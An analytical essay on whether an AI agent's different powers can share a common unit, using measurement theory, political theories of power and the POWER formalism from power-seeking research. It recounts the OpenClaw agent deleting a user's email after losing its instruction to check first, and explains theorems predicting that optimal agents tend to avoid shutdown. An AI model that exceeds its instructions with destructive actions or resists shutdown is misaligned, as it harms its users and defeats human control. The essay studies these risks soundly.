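# Whether different kinds of agent power can be measured on one scale

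## What would it mean to put an agent's powers on one scale?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. An agent connected to a bank account, a mail server or a company's records can pay a bill, write to a customer or delete a file without a person taking each step. Whoever sets up the agent decides which of these powers it gets. If a company runs one agent that can pay invoices and another that can delete the customer database, putting their powers on one scale would mean determining which agent has more power.

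It is easier to have a hunch about how much power an agent has than to explain what that hunch measures, but there are practical reasons to try. A firm with hundreds of agents might like to give each one a budget of power and see which agents exceed it. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* proposes a similar system, in which each component of an AI system has a power score that may not exceed a ceiling called the "power budget". Approval rules raise the same need. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. A firm can easily set a threshold for payments because each has an amount, but changed records and outgoing messages have no such obvious figure.

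Someone choosing between two set-ups of the same agent wants to know which gives the agent less power. For this comparison, OpenAI offers "reach and blast radius", meaning what the agent can access and do, and how much harm remains possible once the security controls are working. Neither has a unit, but there are ways to rate different kinds of action on a single numerical scale. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), for example, a language model rates any action an agent attempts from 0 to 1.

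An accident in February 2026 shows how easily people misjudge the size of a power. Summer Yue, Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research, had tried out OpenClaw, an agent that handles email and calendars, on a small "toy" inbox, with instructions to check before acting. When Yue then used it on the real inbox, it began rapidly deleting mail, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," wrote Yue, who ran to the computer to end it. By Yue's account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) summarises, the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, in which a long-running agent compresses its earlier text to make room for more. Deleting was the same operation in both inboxes, but the agent could reach far more mail in the real one, and the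 instruction to ask first was only text, which the agent could lose.

### Power, permission, authority, impact and risk

"How much an agent can do" can refer to several different quantities, and a scale that works for one may not work for the others.

An agent's power is what it is able to bring about, whether or not anyone allows it. A permission is narrower, since it covers only an operation that a system directly lets the agent perform. An agent can have a permission without having anyone's approval to use it. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment system may accept the request because the vendor and amount fall within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

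Authority lies between permission and power. *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro's paper on access control in computer systems, defines it as the effects a program may cause, either directly by permission or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs. An office agent also works through people, so its authority includes what a colleague does at its request. The computer scientist Alan Karp uses a website's home page to illustrate the difference between permission and authority. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains the page, but a visitor has the authority to see its contents because the server reads the file and displays it on request. Karp adds that authority changes when the program responding to a request changes its behaviour, even if every permission stays the same. This makes it hard to measure an agent's authority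 from its list of permissions alone.

An agent's power can also exceed its authority. An agent that exploits a bug to get around a payment limit has done something that no properly working permission would have allowed.

Impact is what an action changed. OpenAI separates an attempted action from a completed impact, and the Yue case shows why the separation is needed. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them. The impact differs between the two accounts, but the agent's power is the same in both.

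Risk is harm weighted by its chance. In the simplest calculation, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10,000 counts as $100. The grading instructions in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study of agents that quit when a task looks dangerous, cover both likelihood and severity. One of their examples is the deletion of a non-critical cloud file, which the owner could usually recover from the trash or a backup. Replacing the model inside an agent with a more careful one lowers the risk but doesn't change the agent's power.

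"Authority" is the most troublesome of these words because different fields use it for different things. In the Delegation Risk Framework, it is the overlap of power and permission, so an agent has no authority to do what nobody has permitted. OpenAI's guide uses the word similarly, in that a credential the agent's software runs with does not by itself amount to "task authority". Political philosophers use it in a more distant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) concerns the right to issue and enforce directives, and distinguishes this from *de facto* authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them believe it has that right.

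Specialists in access control are also confused by the word. In *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about capability security, Nicol (2026) suggested an umbrella term for permission and authority, and the replies turned into an argument about what those two words mean. Mark Miller, co-author of the definition above, compared the confusion to the long period when people used one set of ideas for both heat and temperature and so could not form a consistent theory of thermodynamics. A scale of power built on the muddled notion would likewise mix two quantities. Authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense is the useful one for comparing agents, because it covers what an agent's permissions lead to and not only what they are called.

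### The office agent

An example with fixed numbers makes it possible to try different scales on the same facts. The numbers are invented. An agent in a company's office, the "office agent", has four powers:

- It can pay money: one payment of up to $5,000, in whole dollars, to one approved payee.
- It can delete data: one database of 40,000 customer records, all of it or nothing.
- It can send messages to outsiders: one message of 1,000 characters, written in 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space), to any outside address.
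- It can run code.

The last of these, running code, comes in two versions. In version A the code runs on a machine cut off from the company's other systems. In version B it runs on a machine that stores the credentials for the other three powers. The list of permissions is the same in both, but in version B a program that the agent writes can pay, erase and send even if the company takes away the agent's own tools for doing so.

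### What the numbers on a scale allow

Measuring these powers means assigning numbers to them, and numbers can carry more or less information. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, without reaching agreement. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) with what is now the standard classification of measurement scales. He argued that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact.

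On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The Mohs scale rates minerals' hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and any other increasing series of numbers would work as well. Changing the numbers this way doesn't change which item is the median, but it can change which of two groups has the larger sum or average. People who score agents' tools add ordinal numbers anyway. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) sort tools into low, medium and high risk, number the tiers 0, 1 and 4, and add the numbers up. One high-risk tool then outscores three medium-risk ones, 4 to 3. If the tiers were numbered 0, 1 and 2, which keeps their order, the three medium-risk tools would score higher, 3 to 2. Iyer and Babu chose the 4 deliberately, so that one irreversible action would count for more than two reversible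 ones. That weighting may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the order of the tiers.

Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal numbers often leads to fruitful results, but added that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between the numbers are unequal.

An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, and averages make sense, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, and 140 is not twice 86. Replacing every number *x* on an interval scale with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, loses no information.

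A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only way to convert between its units is to multiply by a positive constant. Length, mass, temperature in kelvins and sums of money are all measured on ratio scales. A payment of $5,000 is five times a payment of $1,000, and it is still five times as large when both are expressed in cents.

Some uses of a scale require more than others. An approval threshold only requires ranking powers, since everything at or above a certain level goes to a person for approval. Saying that one set-up gives an agent twice as much power as another requires a ratio scale. A budget also requires a ratio scale, and the sum of two amounts of power must be meaningful.

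It may not even be possible to rank every set of powers against every other. That would take a total order, in which, of any two things, one is larger or they are equal, as with payments ranked by amount. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. Inclusion is a natural partial order on sets of powers. An agent that can pay and send messages holds more than one that can only pay, and this comparison needs no unit. But inclusion doesn't rank an agent that can only pay against one that can only delete. The office agent's four powers in version A can make up 16 different sets, counting the empty one, and these form 120 pairs. Inclusion ranks 65 of the pairs and leaves 55 unranked, including the pair in the opening question.

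Two agents that inclusion does not rank are not necessarily equal in power. If the paying agent and the deleting agent were equal, giving either one an extra power would put it ahead, just as adding a gram to one side tips a balance holding two equal weights. But when the paying agent also gains the power to send messages, inclusion still does not rank it against the deleting agent.

### Three tests for a common unit

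With a common unit, one could state, compare and add amounts of different powers. Any candidate unit therefore has to pass tests of comparison, redescription and combination.

Comparison means that any two powers can be ranked or found equal in the unit. According to *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, the physicist Norman Campbell's first requirement for measurement was that things can be put in order by a transitive and asymmetrical relation. If deleting the database is a greater power than making the payment, and making the payment is a greater power than sending the message, then deleting the database must be a greater power than sending the message, and making the payment cannot also be a greater power than deleting the database. Inclusion meets these conditions wherever it applies, but it fails the comparison test because it leaves 55 pairs unranked.

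The redescription test requires that the result stay the same when someone describes the same facts in other words. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's reasoning, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to record a length, so conclusions should not depend on which of them one picks. Crude measures of power fail here at once. Take the largest number attached to each power: 40,000 records against 5,000 dollars, so deletion wins. Write the payment in cents and it is 40,000 against 500,000, so payment wins, though nothing in the office has changed. Counting permissions does no better. The office agent has four, but a programmer could list "pay $1", "pay $2" and so on up to "pay $5,000" as separate permissions of which the agent may use only one, and the count would jump to 5,003. (A change in the facts is another matter. If the company starts keeping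 a backup of the database, a good measure may well give a different answer.)

The combination test concerns what two powers amount to when one agent holds both. Lengths simply add, so a two-metre rod laid end to end with a three-metre rod measures five metres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how early measurement theorists proved that an ordering and a suitable way of joining things are enough to make addition meaningful. Companies often join powers by granting them to the same agent, but these powers don't add like lengths. In version B of the office agent, the power to run code already reaches the payment account, so adding the two separate amounts would count the payment twice. In other cases, the sum is less than the combined power. OpenAI's guide warns that access to sensitive data, paired with the ability to send things outside, creates a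 path for disclosure, which neither power opens alone.

One member of the British committee had argued that a law about the size of sensations is meaningless until somebody defines what adding them means, and the same objection applies to amounts of power. Stevens thought this too strict, because some scales can be constructed without physically adding anything. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey later gave his view a mathematical basis by showing that one can sometimes build additive scales for two attributes, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, by observing only their joint effect on a third, such as its volume. So a common unit for powers doesn't require combining them physically, as one lays rods end to end, and the rule for combining them need not be plain addition. There must still be some rule, because the owner of a budget has to know how much of it is left once the agent receives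 a second power.

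## Is power enough like money to have a common unit?

Money gives unlike goods a common unit. A sack of rice and a haircut each have a price, so anyone can compare the two or add them up. In the twentieth century, some scholars of politics hoped that power could do the same for their subject, and others spent decades arguing that it could not. They had senators and armies in mind, but a president's veto and a country's navy are as hard to compare as a payment and a deletion by a software agent.

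### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl started from the everyday idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. A full description of that power has five parts. The base of a US president's power over Congress consists of resources such as the ability to veto bills and hand out government jobs. Threatening a veto is a means of using that base. The scope is the range of responses the president can bring about, such as the passing of a bill, and the respondents are the people who give those responses. The amount is how much the president's action changes the chance of a response.

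Dahl put a number on the amount:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the response if the actor does something to bring it about, and *p*₂ is the probability if the actor does nothing. In one invented example, a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a book over the holidays, but a 99 percent chance if Dahl threatens to fail the student for not reading it, so *M* is 0.98. An *M* of zero means the actor has no power. *M* is negative when the actor's attempt makes the response less likely, as when a son reliably goes swimming if his father asks him to mow the lawn.

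*M* looks promising as a common unit because it is a plain number with a true zero, but it doesn't distinguish the office agent's power to make the payment from its power to make the deletion. If the agent makes the payment, the money almost certainly arrives, and if it doesn't, no money arrives, so *M* is close to 1. The same is true of the deletion, although strictly the deletion falls outside the definition, because Dahl confined power to relations among people. The two powers come out equal only because *M* measures how reliably an actor gets a result and ignores how large the result is.

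Dahl did not expect *M* to settle comparisons between different matters. Suppose a professor can, with a probability close to 1, get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. Suppose also that the New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought we could not determine which has more power, because there is no valid way to combine scope, the number of respondents and the change in probability into one scale.

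Of the properties of power that Dahl compared, only the change in probability, *M*, has a natural order. To illustrate the problem with scope, he imagined a father who can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, and a neighbour who can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Counting responses ranks the first father higher, two to one. Ranking scopes by inclusion is stricter and leaves the two men unranked, because neither scope contains the other. Counting respondents is no easier, since swaying 49 undergraduates on a school bill is hardly the same as swaying 49 senators. Researchers therefore have to decide that two powers are comparable before they can rank them by *M*. Dahl left "comparable" undefined and held that each researcher must define it to suit the purpose of the study.

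Dahl's own research shows how much depends on that decision. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Only three senators were in the top group on both lists. Senator Millikin came second on taxes but fell into the bottom group on foreign policy, so his place on a combined list would have depended on how much each subject counted. Dahl also pointed out that if one of the top three, Senator Hoey, had just copied the votes of another, Senator George, the method would have ranked Hoey as high as George even though Hoey had influenced no one.

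### A currency of politics

In 1927, thirty years before Dahl's paper, George Catlin argued that the study of politics could not become a science until it found a unit of value. "Without measurement physics, without money economics, could not have become sciences", he wrote, in a passage the political scientist David Baldwin quotes in *Money and Power* (1971).

In the 1960s the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch described politics as an exchange and proposed that power itself is its currency. In the simplest case, a group supports a ruler in return for a particular decision, which Deutsch likened to barter. In a larger society, people give their leaders general support, the leaders take on general responsibility, and power is the medium that makes this exchange easier. Parsons called it "a generalized symbolic medium which circulates much like money", and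 held that, like money, it also measures the things people exchange. Both writers also suggested that physical force backs power as gold once backed paper money.

If they were right, one could state any two powers in the same unit, as one can with prices. But Baldwin notes that even Parsons thought power harder to measure than money because it is hierarchical, and that even Deutsch thought people could quantify power only "far more imperfectly" than other currencies.

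### Why Baldwin rejected the comparison

Baldwin first objected that Parsons and Deutsch should have compared power to purchasing power, not money. Power in Dahl's sense is a relation, and so is purchasing power, which exists between a buyer and a seller. Money is a resource that a person can hold without having any purchasing power. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could have had a chest full of coins but no purchasing power until somebody else arrived. Similarly, an American quarter buys nothing from a French vending machine.

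Baldwin looked to the symbols of legitimate power, such as votes, titles, badges and uniforms, as the nearest political counterpart to money. Someone who isn't a police officer can put on the uniform and exercise an officer's power, at least for a while. The credentials an agent's software uses work in much the same way, since the payment system accepts whoever presents them. But a badge or credential works only for certain acts towards certain people.

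A common unit of value comes from agreement. Baldwin imagines an economy with 500,000 goods and services and no money. Each would need a price in terms of each of the other 499,999, which makes about 125 billion exchange rates. Once people agree to state every price in one good, such as gold or rice, 499,999 prices are enough. Being easy to count doesn't make something a common unit, since pigs and woodpecker scalps are as easy to count as dollars. Soldiers, tanks and votes are easy to count too, but nobody has agreed how many votes a tank is worth. The office agent's powers also have numbers attached (5,000 dollars, 40,000 records, 1,000 characters), but there is no exchange rate between them.

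Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that political resources convert poorly into one another, which suggests that the problem is more than the lack of an agreed exchange rate. The ease of turning one kind of power into another is usually called fungibility. In the strict sense, as Guzzini explains in *Power analysis* (2010), a good is fungible if another of the same kind can freely replace it without loss of value, as one banknote replaces another. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a government with the means to deter a nuclear attack will struggle to turn them into leadership of the world's poorer countries.

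When a strong country loses to a weak one, observers who assume that resources are equally useful in every contest tend to conclude that it had the resources but lacked the skill or the will to use them. That explanation makes any estimate of power impossible to disprove. Baldwin instead compared such a country to a card player who has a great bridge hand but is playing poker.

Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, had published exactly the kind of score that Baldwin was attacking. Cline's formula for the power of a state was:

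perceived power = (critical mass + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + will)

Cline rated 40 countries, giving the United States 35 units and the Soviet Union 67.5, nearly twice as many. Part of the gap came from strategic purpose, for which he gave the Soviet Union 0.8 and the United States 0.3 because he thought a country with clear plans for expansion deserved a high mark. That mark is part of the multiplier, so it affects the value of everything else in the formula, including "critical mass," which combines population and territory. Baldwin objected that the formula leaves out whom a state is trying to influence and what it wants them to do. Without that, it is hard to say what having twice the power would mean, or what evidence could show the figure to be wrong.

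A resource can also become a liability when the setting changes. In Baldwin's examples, threatening voters with a nuclear attack would hurt a candidate for mayor of New Haven, and having nuclear weapons would hurt a country that wants one of its citizens to become UN Secretary-General. Weapons suited to a first strike may also weaken a country's ability to deter one. No single positive number can represent a resource that helps in one setting and hurts in another. More money, by contrast, almost always means more purchasing power, so savings prepare a household for both small and large troubles.

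This last argument applies only partly to software agents. An office agent that gains the power to delete the database can still make every payment it could make before, and nothing forces it to use the new power. It could lose power only where that power depends on people. For instance, a supplier who learned that the agent can erase records might stop sending it any. The argument about conversion, however, applies to machines as much as to governments.

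Baldwin concluded that power's lack of a common denominator is "a real-world constraint to be lived with" and not a problem of method that better research would solve. Economists could use money as a common unit because it was already in circulation, while political scientists had no equivalent for power.

Baldwin conceded that some political resources are more fungible than others, and that one could rank them roughly by how many situations, people and purposes they work for. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises would come near the top, with hula hoops and two-headed goats near the bottom. He expected people to disagree about much of the order, and thought nothing else on the list came close to money. Such a ranking only orders kinds of resource by versatility, so it can't be used to work out how much of one equals a given amount of another.

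### Attempts to measure power anyway

The economist John Harsanyi thought measures like Dahl's were flawed because they covered only effects. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, Harsanyi (1962) added opportunity costs, meaning what people give up by choosing one course over another. These include the cost to A of using the power and the cost to B of refusing. Suppose two managers can each get an employee to work on a Sunday, one by asking and the other only by paying a month's wages. *M* is the same for both, but the first manager's power is much cheaper to use. Rausser and Swinnen credit Harsanyi with bringing the mathematics of game theory to a subject that only sociologists had studied until then.

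Costs are quantities, so they look more like a common unit than *M* does. But the cost of using a power doesn't help much with the office agent, because it spends the company's money and gives up almost nothing by deleting records. The cost of refusing depends on who is refusing. A threat to erase the 40,000 records puts heavy pressure on a company without a backup and hardly any on a company with one, so this cost measures a relation between the agent and a particular company, much as Baldwin said it would.

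In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman tied power to getting one's way. Roughly, a person has power over an issue if it would turn out whichever way that person wanted. A second paper, *On the Measurement of Power* (1974), addressed how to measure such power. Comparing power across different issues requires a common unit. If one agent decides whether a bill gets paid and another decides whether a database survives, each has full power over one issue. To say which has more power overall, we need to weight the issues against each other, and knowing who gets their way on each issue doesn't determine what the weights should be.

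Robert Art, a scholar of international relations, argued in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) that military power also gives a country influence over non-military matters, partly through its side effects and partly because governments link one issue to another when they bargain. A country that protects an ally with its army can ask for a trade concession in return. Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999), published in the same issue of *Security Studies*.

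Twenty years earlier, Baldwin had objected to treating force as the "ultimate" form of power. The phrase implies that all kinds of power can be ranked on one scale of effectiveness, but most states settle most of their disputes without force, and force can backfire. Baldwin suspected, for example, that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had caused lasting resentment against the Soviet Union. An analyst should therefore start by assuming that a resource works only in its own setting, and relax that assumption where there is evidence that the resource can be converted for use in another. Art's linked bargains are evidence of this kind, but each requires a partner who happens to want protection and has something to offer for it, so they are closer to barter than to spending money.

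Art also argued, more modestly, that leaders do at times form a rough sense of one another's strength, even if nobody can measure capabilities cleanly. Guzzini accepts this but replies that such estimates work only to the extent that leaders share them: "Before diplomats can start counting, they must first agree in what counts." On this view, the rough measure is a convention that anyone can challenge.

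A company has an easier task than the diplomats because it can impose a convention on its own agents. It could count deleting the database as 50 points and making the payment as 10, and budget on that basis. But these points would lack a check that prices have. If a shop sells bread too cheaply, it runs out and the owner notices. Nobody trades deletions for payments, so a company that set the rate at 50 to 10 when it should have been 500 to 10 might not discover the mistake until it had lost a database.

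### Which of the four powers convert

Whether the office agent's powers have anything like an exchange rate depends on which powers the agent can convert into which others. The table shows what it would take for each power in the left column to substitute for the others.

| Power held | Paying money | Deleting data | Sending messages | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying money | – | if the payee deletes data for a fee | if the payee sends mail for a fee | if the payee rents out computers |
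| Deleting data | no | – | no | no |
| Sending messages | if a recipient agrees to pay | if a recipient agrees to delete | – | if a recipient agrees to run the code |
| Running code, version A | no | no | no | – |
| Running code, version B | yes | yes | yes | – |

The power to make payments is the most promising candidate for a common currency, since money can buy computing time. At an invented price of $2 an hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours. But the office agent can pay only one approved payee, so the conversion works if that payee rents out computers but not if it sells stationery. The money is therefore much less fungible for the agent than for the company. The agent also cannot convert computing time back into money, because it has no way to sell unused hours and collect the proceeds.

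An agent gets nothing in exchange for deleting records, and once they are gone, it has used up its power to delete them. The agent might extort something by threatening to delete them instead, but it would have to send a message, and the result would depend on whether the recipient believed the threat and cared.

Agents convert messages into other kinds of power by persuading people, so the conversion rate depends on chance. A 1,000-character message might persuade a stranger to pay a bill or run a program, or it might go straight to a spam folder. Dahl's *M* fits this case well because it is the chance that the recipient does as asked after getting the message, minus the chance that they would do the same thing without it. But *M* has to be calculated separately for each recipient and each request.

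In version A, running code doesn't let the agent pay, delete or send, but in version B it allows all three through the stored credentials. Running code in version B therefore ranks above any one of those powers alone, but this ranking doesn't give an exchange rate. A short program that uses the credentials can move the whole $5,000, and a thousand more hours of computing would not raise that limit.

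Baldwin doubted that a currency of power would be welcome even if someone could create it. A police officer's badge gives power only for narrow purposes, and Baldwin suspected that such restrictions help to keep governments limited. In a totalitarian state, by contrast, membership of the ruling party gives power almost everywhere. The machine in version B gives an agent similarly broad power. A company that wants to keep its agents' powers separate therefore has reason to prefer version A and to choose a payee who sells only stationery.

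## Can powers be compared by how well they serve many goals?

Baldwin ranked money above hula hoops because money serves more purposes, but he didn't quantify the difference. A theory from research on AI agents quantifies such differences by averaging how well an agent could do, from its present position, at each of a large collection of possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call this average POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to find out whether capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, but POWER could also serve as a common unit for comparing different kinds of power.

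### How POWER works

Calculating POWER requires first describing the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This model lists the states the situation can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the agent got there. In a model of the office, "database intact, no money sent" could be one state and "database gone, no money sent" another.

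A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number, with higher numbers for states that fit the goal better. The reward function for the payee's goal, for example, might give 1 to every state in which the payee has the money and 0 to the rest. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. For a given goal, the optimal value of a state is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting there could expect.

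With these pieces, the definition is:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *R* is a reward function picked at random from the chosen collection of goals, *V*(*s*, *R*) is the optimal value of *s* for that goal, and E is the average over the random choices of *R*. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step. Without it, the figure would usually grow without limit as *γ* approached 1.

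The formula becomes simpler if the agent has only one choice to make. Suppose it can move in one step to any of *k* end states and then stays there for good. It collects the same reward *r* at every later step, so the discounted total, *γr* + *γ*²*r* + *γ*³*r* + …, is *γr*/(1 − *γ*). Multiplying by the fraction in front leaves *r*. POWER is then the best reward among the end states, averaged over the goals. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 2/3 for two end states and 3/4 for three. An agent with no choice has one end state and scores 1/2, the average reward of that state.

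### Scoring the office agent

The table applies this formula to some of the office agent's powers, each in a small model of its own.

| Power | How the model describes it | End states | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | all the records or none | 2 | 0.6667 |
| Paying money | any whole-dollar sum from 0 to 5,000 | 5,001 | 0.9998 |
| Paying money | paid or not paid | 2 | 0.6667 |

In the first two rows, paying is the greater power by a wide margin for a scale that runs from 1/2 to 1. In the third row the two powers are equal, though only the written description of the payment has changed. POWER therefore fails the redescription test. The facts give no reason to prefer either description, because some goals depend on the exact sum and others only on whether the payee gets anything.

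If the company let the agent delete any selection of records, there would be 2^40,000 end states, and the score for deleting would be much closer to 1 than the score for paying. This time the agent really has gained power, so its score ought to rise. But the size of the rise depends on treating every selection as a separate outcome with an independent reward. The rewards for losing 100 customers' records and losing 101 then differ as much, on average, as the rewards for losing none and losing all of them.

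The scores also fail the combination test. When both powers are described as yes-or-no choices, an agent that can pay and delete has four end states and a POWER of 4/5. The separate scores add up to 4/3, above the scale's maximum of 1. Subtracting the 1/2 that a powerless agent gets doesn't help, because each power then adds 1/6 but the two together add 3/10, not 1/3. And if the rewards ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, every score would go up by 1, so the zero is as arbitrary as the zero in Celsius. A company could not say that one agent has twice the POWER of another, or subtract an agent's POWER from a budget.

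### What the theorems prove

The theorems in Turner and colleagues' paper don't require evenly spread goals. Under one of them, state A has at least as much POWER as state B "for most goals" if the agent's options at A contain a copy of its options at B. A copy has the same pattern of options but different states. "For most goals" means that if we take any collection of goals and reshuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, at least as many of the reshuffled collections give A the higher POWER as give it to B.

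A related theorem shows that, under further conditions, the action that leads to more options is optimal for most goals. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, and almost any other state offers more options. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown.

The first theorem can compare two of the office agent's powers if one model contains both, with a fork where one branch lets the agent pay and the other lets it delete. The paying branch has 5,001 end states and the deleting branch has two, so paying has at least as much POWER for most goals. The order can reverse for goals that depend heavily on whether the records survive and very little on the exact payment. For example, if the rewards for the payment states fall between 0.45 and 0.55, and the rewards for keeping and losing the database fall anywhere between 0 and 1, paying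 has a POWER of about 0.55 and deleting has 0.67.

This example is consistent with the theorem because the theorem counts reshuffles. There are 12,512,503 ways to choose which two of the 5,003 end states get the wide range of rewards, and deleting is favored in exactly one of them, though that may be the only one that matters to a company that cares about its records. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they weight every reshuffle equally, and that some may be more likely than others in practice.

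If one position's options include all of another's without any relabelling of states, that position has at least as much POWER for every collection of goals. Running code in version B, for example, has at least as much POWER as paying alone. POWER therefore never contradicts a ranking by inclusion. All further comparisons based on POWER depend on relabelling, which means substituting one state for another.

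Even the orderings "for most goals" hold only between pairs of states. The reshuffles that put A above B need not be the ones that put B above C, so the whole ranking may not hold under most reshuffles. The theorems also compare states only within a single model, so they are no evidence that a score of 0.67 in a model of the office means the same as 0.67 in a model of a power station. A state with more POWER also isn't always the best one to head for. In one of the paper's small examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of the goals because it takes the agent on a detour.

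### Which states count as different

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the theorem about shutdown by changing how the states are described. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem that predicted agents would avoid shutdown now predicts that most would choose Dreamland.

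Thorstad sees two ways to respond, both awkward for the theory. One is that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case their designers have an easy way to make them safe. The other is that agents would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too. Thorstad finds the second response more plausible.

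The isolated machine in version A is a Dreamland of this kind. A one-megabyte disk can hold about 2^8,000,000 patterns, so running code there has higher POWER than paying the supplier or deleting any selection of the records, even though the patterns affect nobody outside the machine. To avoid this result, someone has to decide which differences between states matter.

A company could settle the matter by using one list of states for all its agents, which would make its scores consistent. But splitting the payment into 5,001 states and the deletion into two would give paying more weight, just as assigning it more points would, and the choice to do so would be harder to see.

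### Which goals count

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves a limit on how far a better definition of power can remove the dependence on goals. Tarsney treats power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to the possible outcomes. A ranking of positions by power would predict choices if an agent with unknown goals were at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two positions. No complete ranking can guarantee this without some knowledge of how the agent's goals arose.

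A four-outcome version of Tarsney's proof shows why. Suppose a random draw decides which of four suppliers gets a contract. One agent can exclude any one supplier, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. A second agent can give any one supplier a 1/2 chance, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. If goals are evenly spread, both agents have a POWER of exactly 0.6.

If the goal is only to avoid one bad supplier, and any other is worth 1, striking out the bad one gives a value of 1 and loading the draw gives 5/6. If only one supplier is any good, striking one out gives 1/3 and loading the draw gives 1/2. So although the two agents tie at 0.6, the power to strike out a supplier is more useful to someone easy to please, and the power to load the draw is more useful to someone hard to please.

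Tarsney's definitions leave such pairs unranked. They work best near the extremes, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position for any goal, but office agents have far less power than that.

A looser definition of power also has a drawback. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that if power just means being able to pursue one's ends without cost, it is useful by definition, and proving that it is useful achieves nothing. Tarsney grants that the simplest results about inclusion are elementary, but replies that they still have consequences, such as implying that an agent may accept some risk to gain power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires and finds that they bias an agent towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving its desires. A company could not use either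 bias to determine whether the power to pay or the power to delete is greater.

Thorstad also objects to counting reshuffled goals at all. He values helping an elderly woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a goal under which robbery is best, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of reshuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

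This is a serious problem for anyone using the theorems to forecast what agents will do. It matters less for measuring power, which doesn't depend on an agent's inclinations. A company worried that a criminal might take over its agent has good reason to consider goals the agent doesn't have. But criminals' goals aren't evenly spread over the possible states of an office, and basing a score on a criminal's likely goals would require estimating them.

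### Perfect play

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Turner and colleagues note that this can give odd results. For example, any reader could buy a winning lottery ticket by making the right choices, but it would be strange to say that readers have the power to win the lottery. Similarly, one of the 27^1,000 texts that the office agent could send might persuade a bank clerk to empty an account, and an agent that played perfectly would know which one.

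They propose replacing perfect play with the best plan the agent knows. In one example, an agent could reach five end states but must learn how. With evenly spread goals, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reliably reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. An office agent's score would then rise whenever a better model replaced the old one, even if its permissions stayed the same. This fits the idea of power as ability, but measuring it would require finding out what the agent knows how to do.

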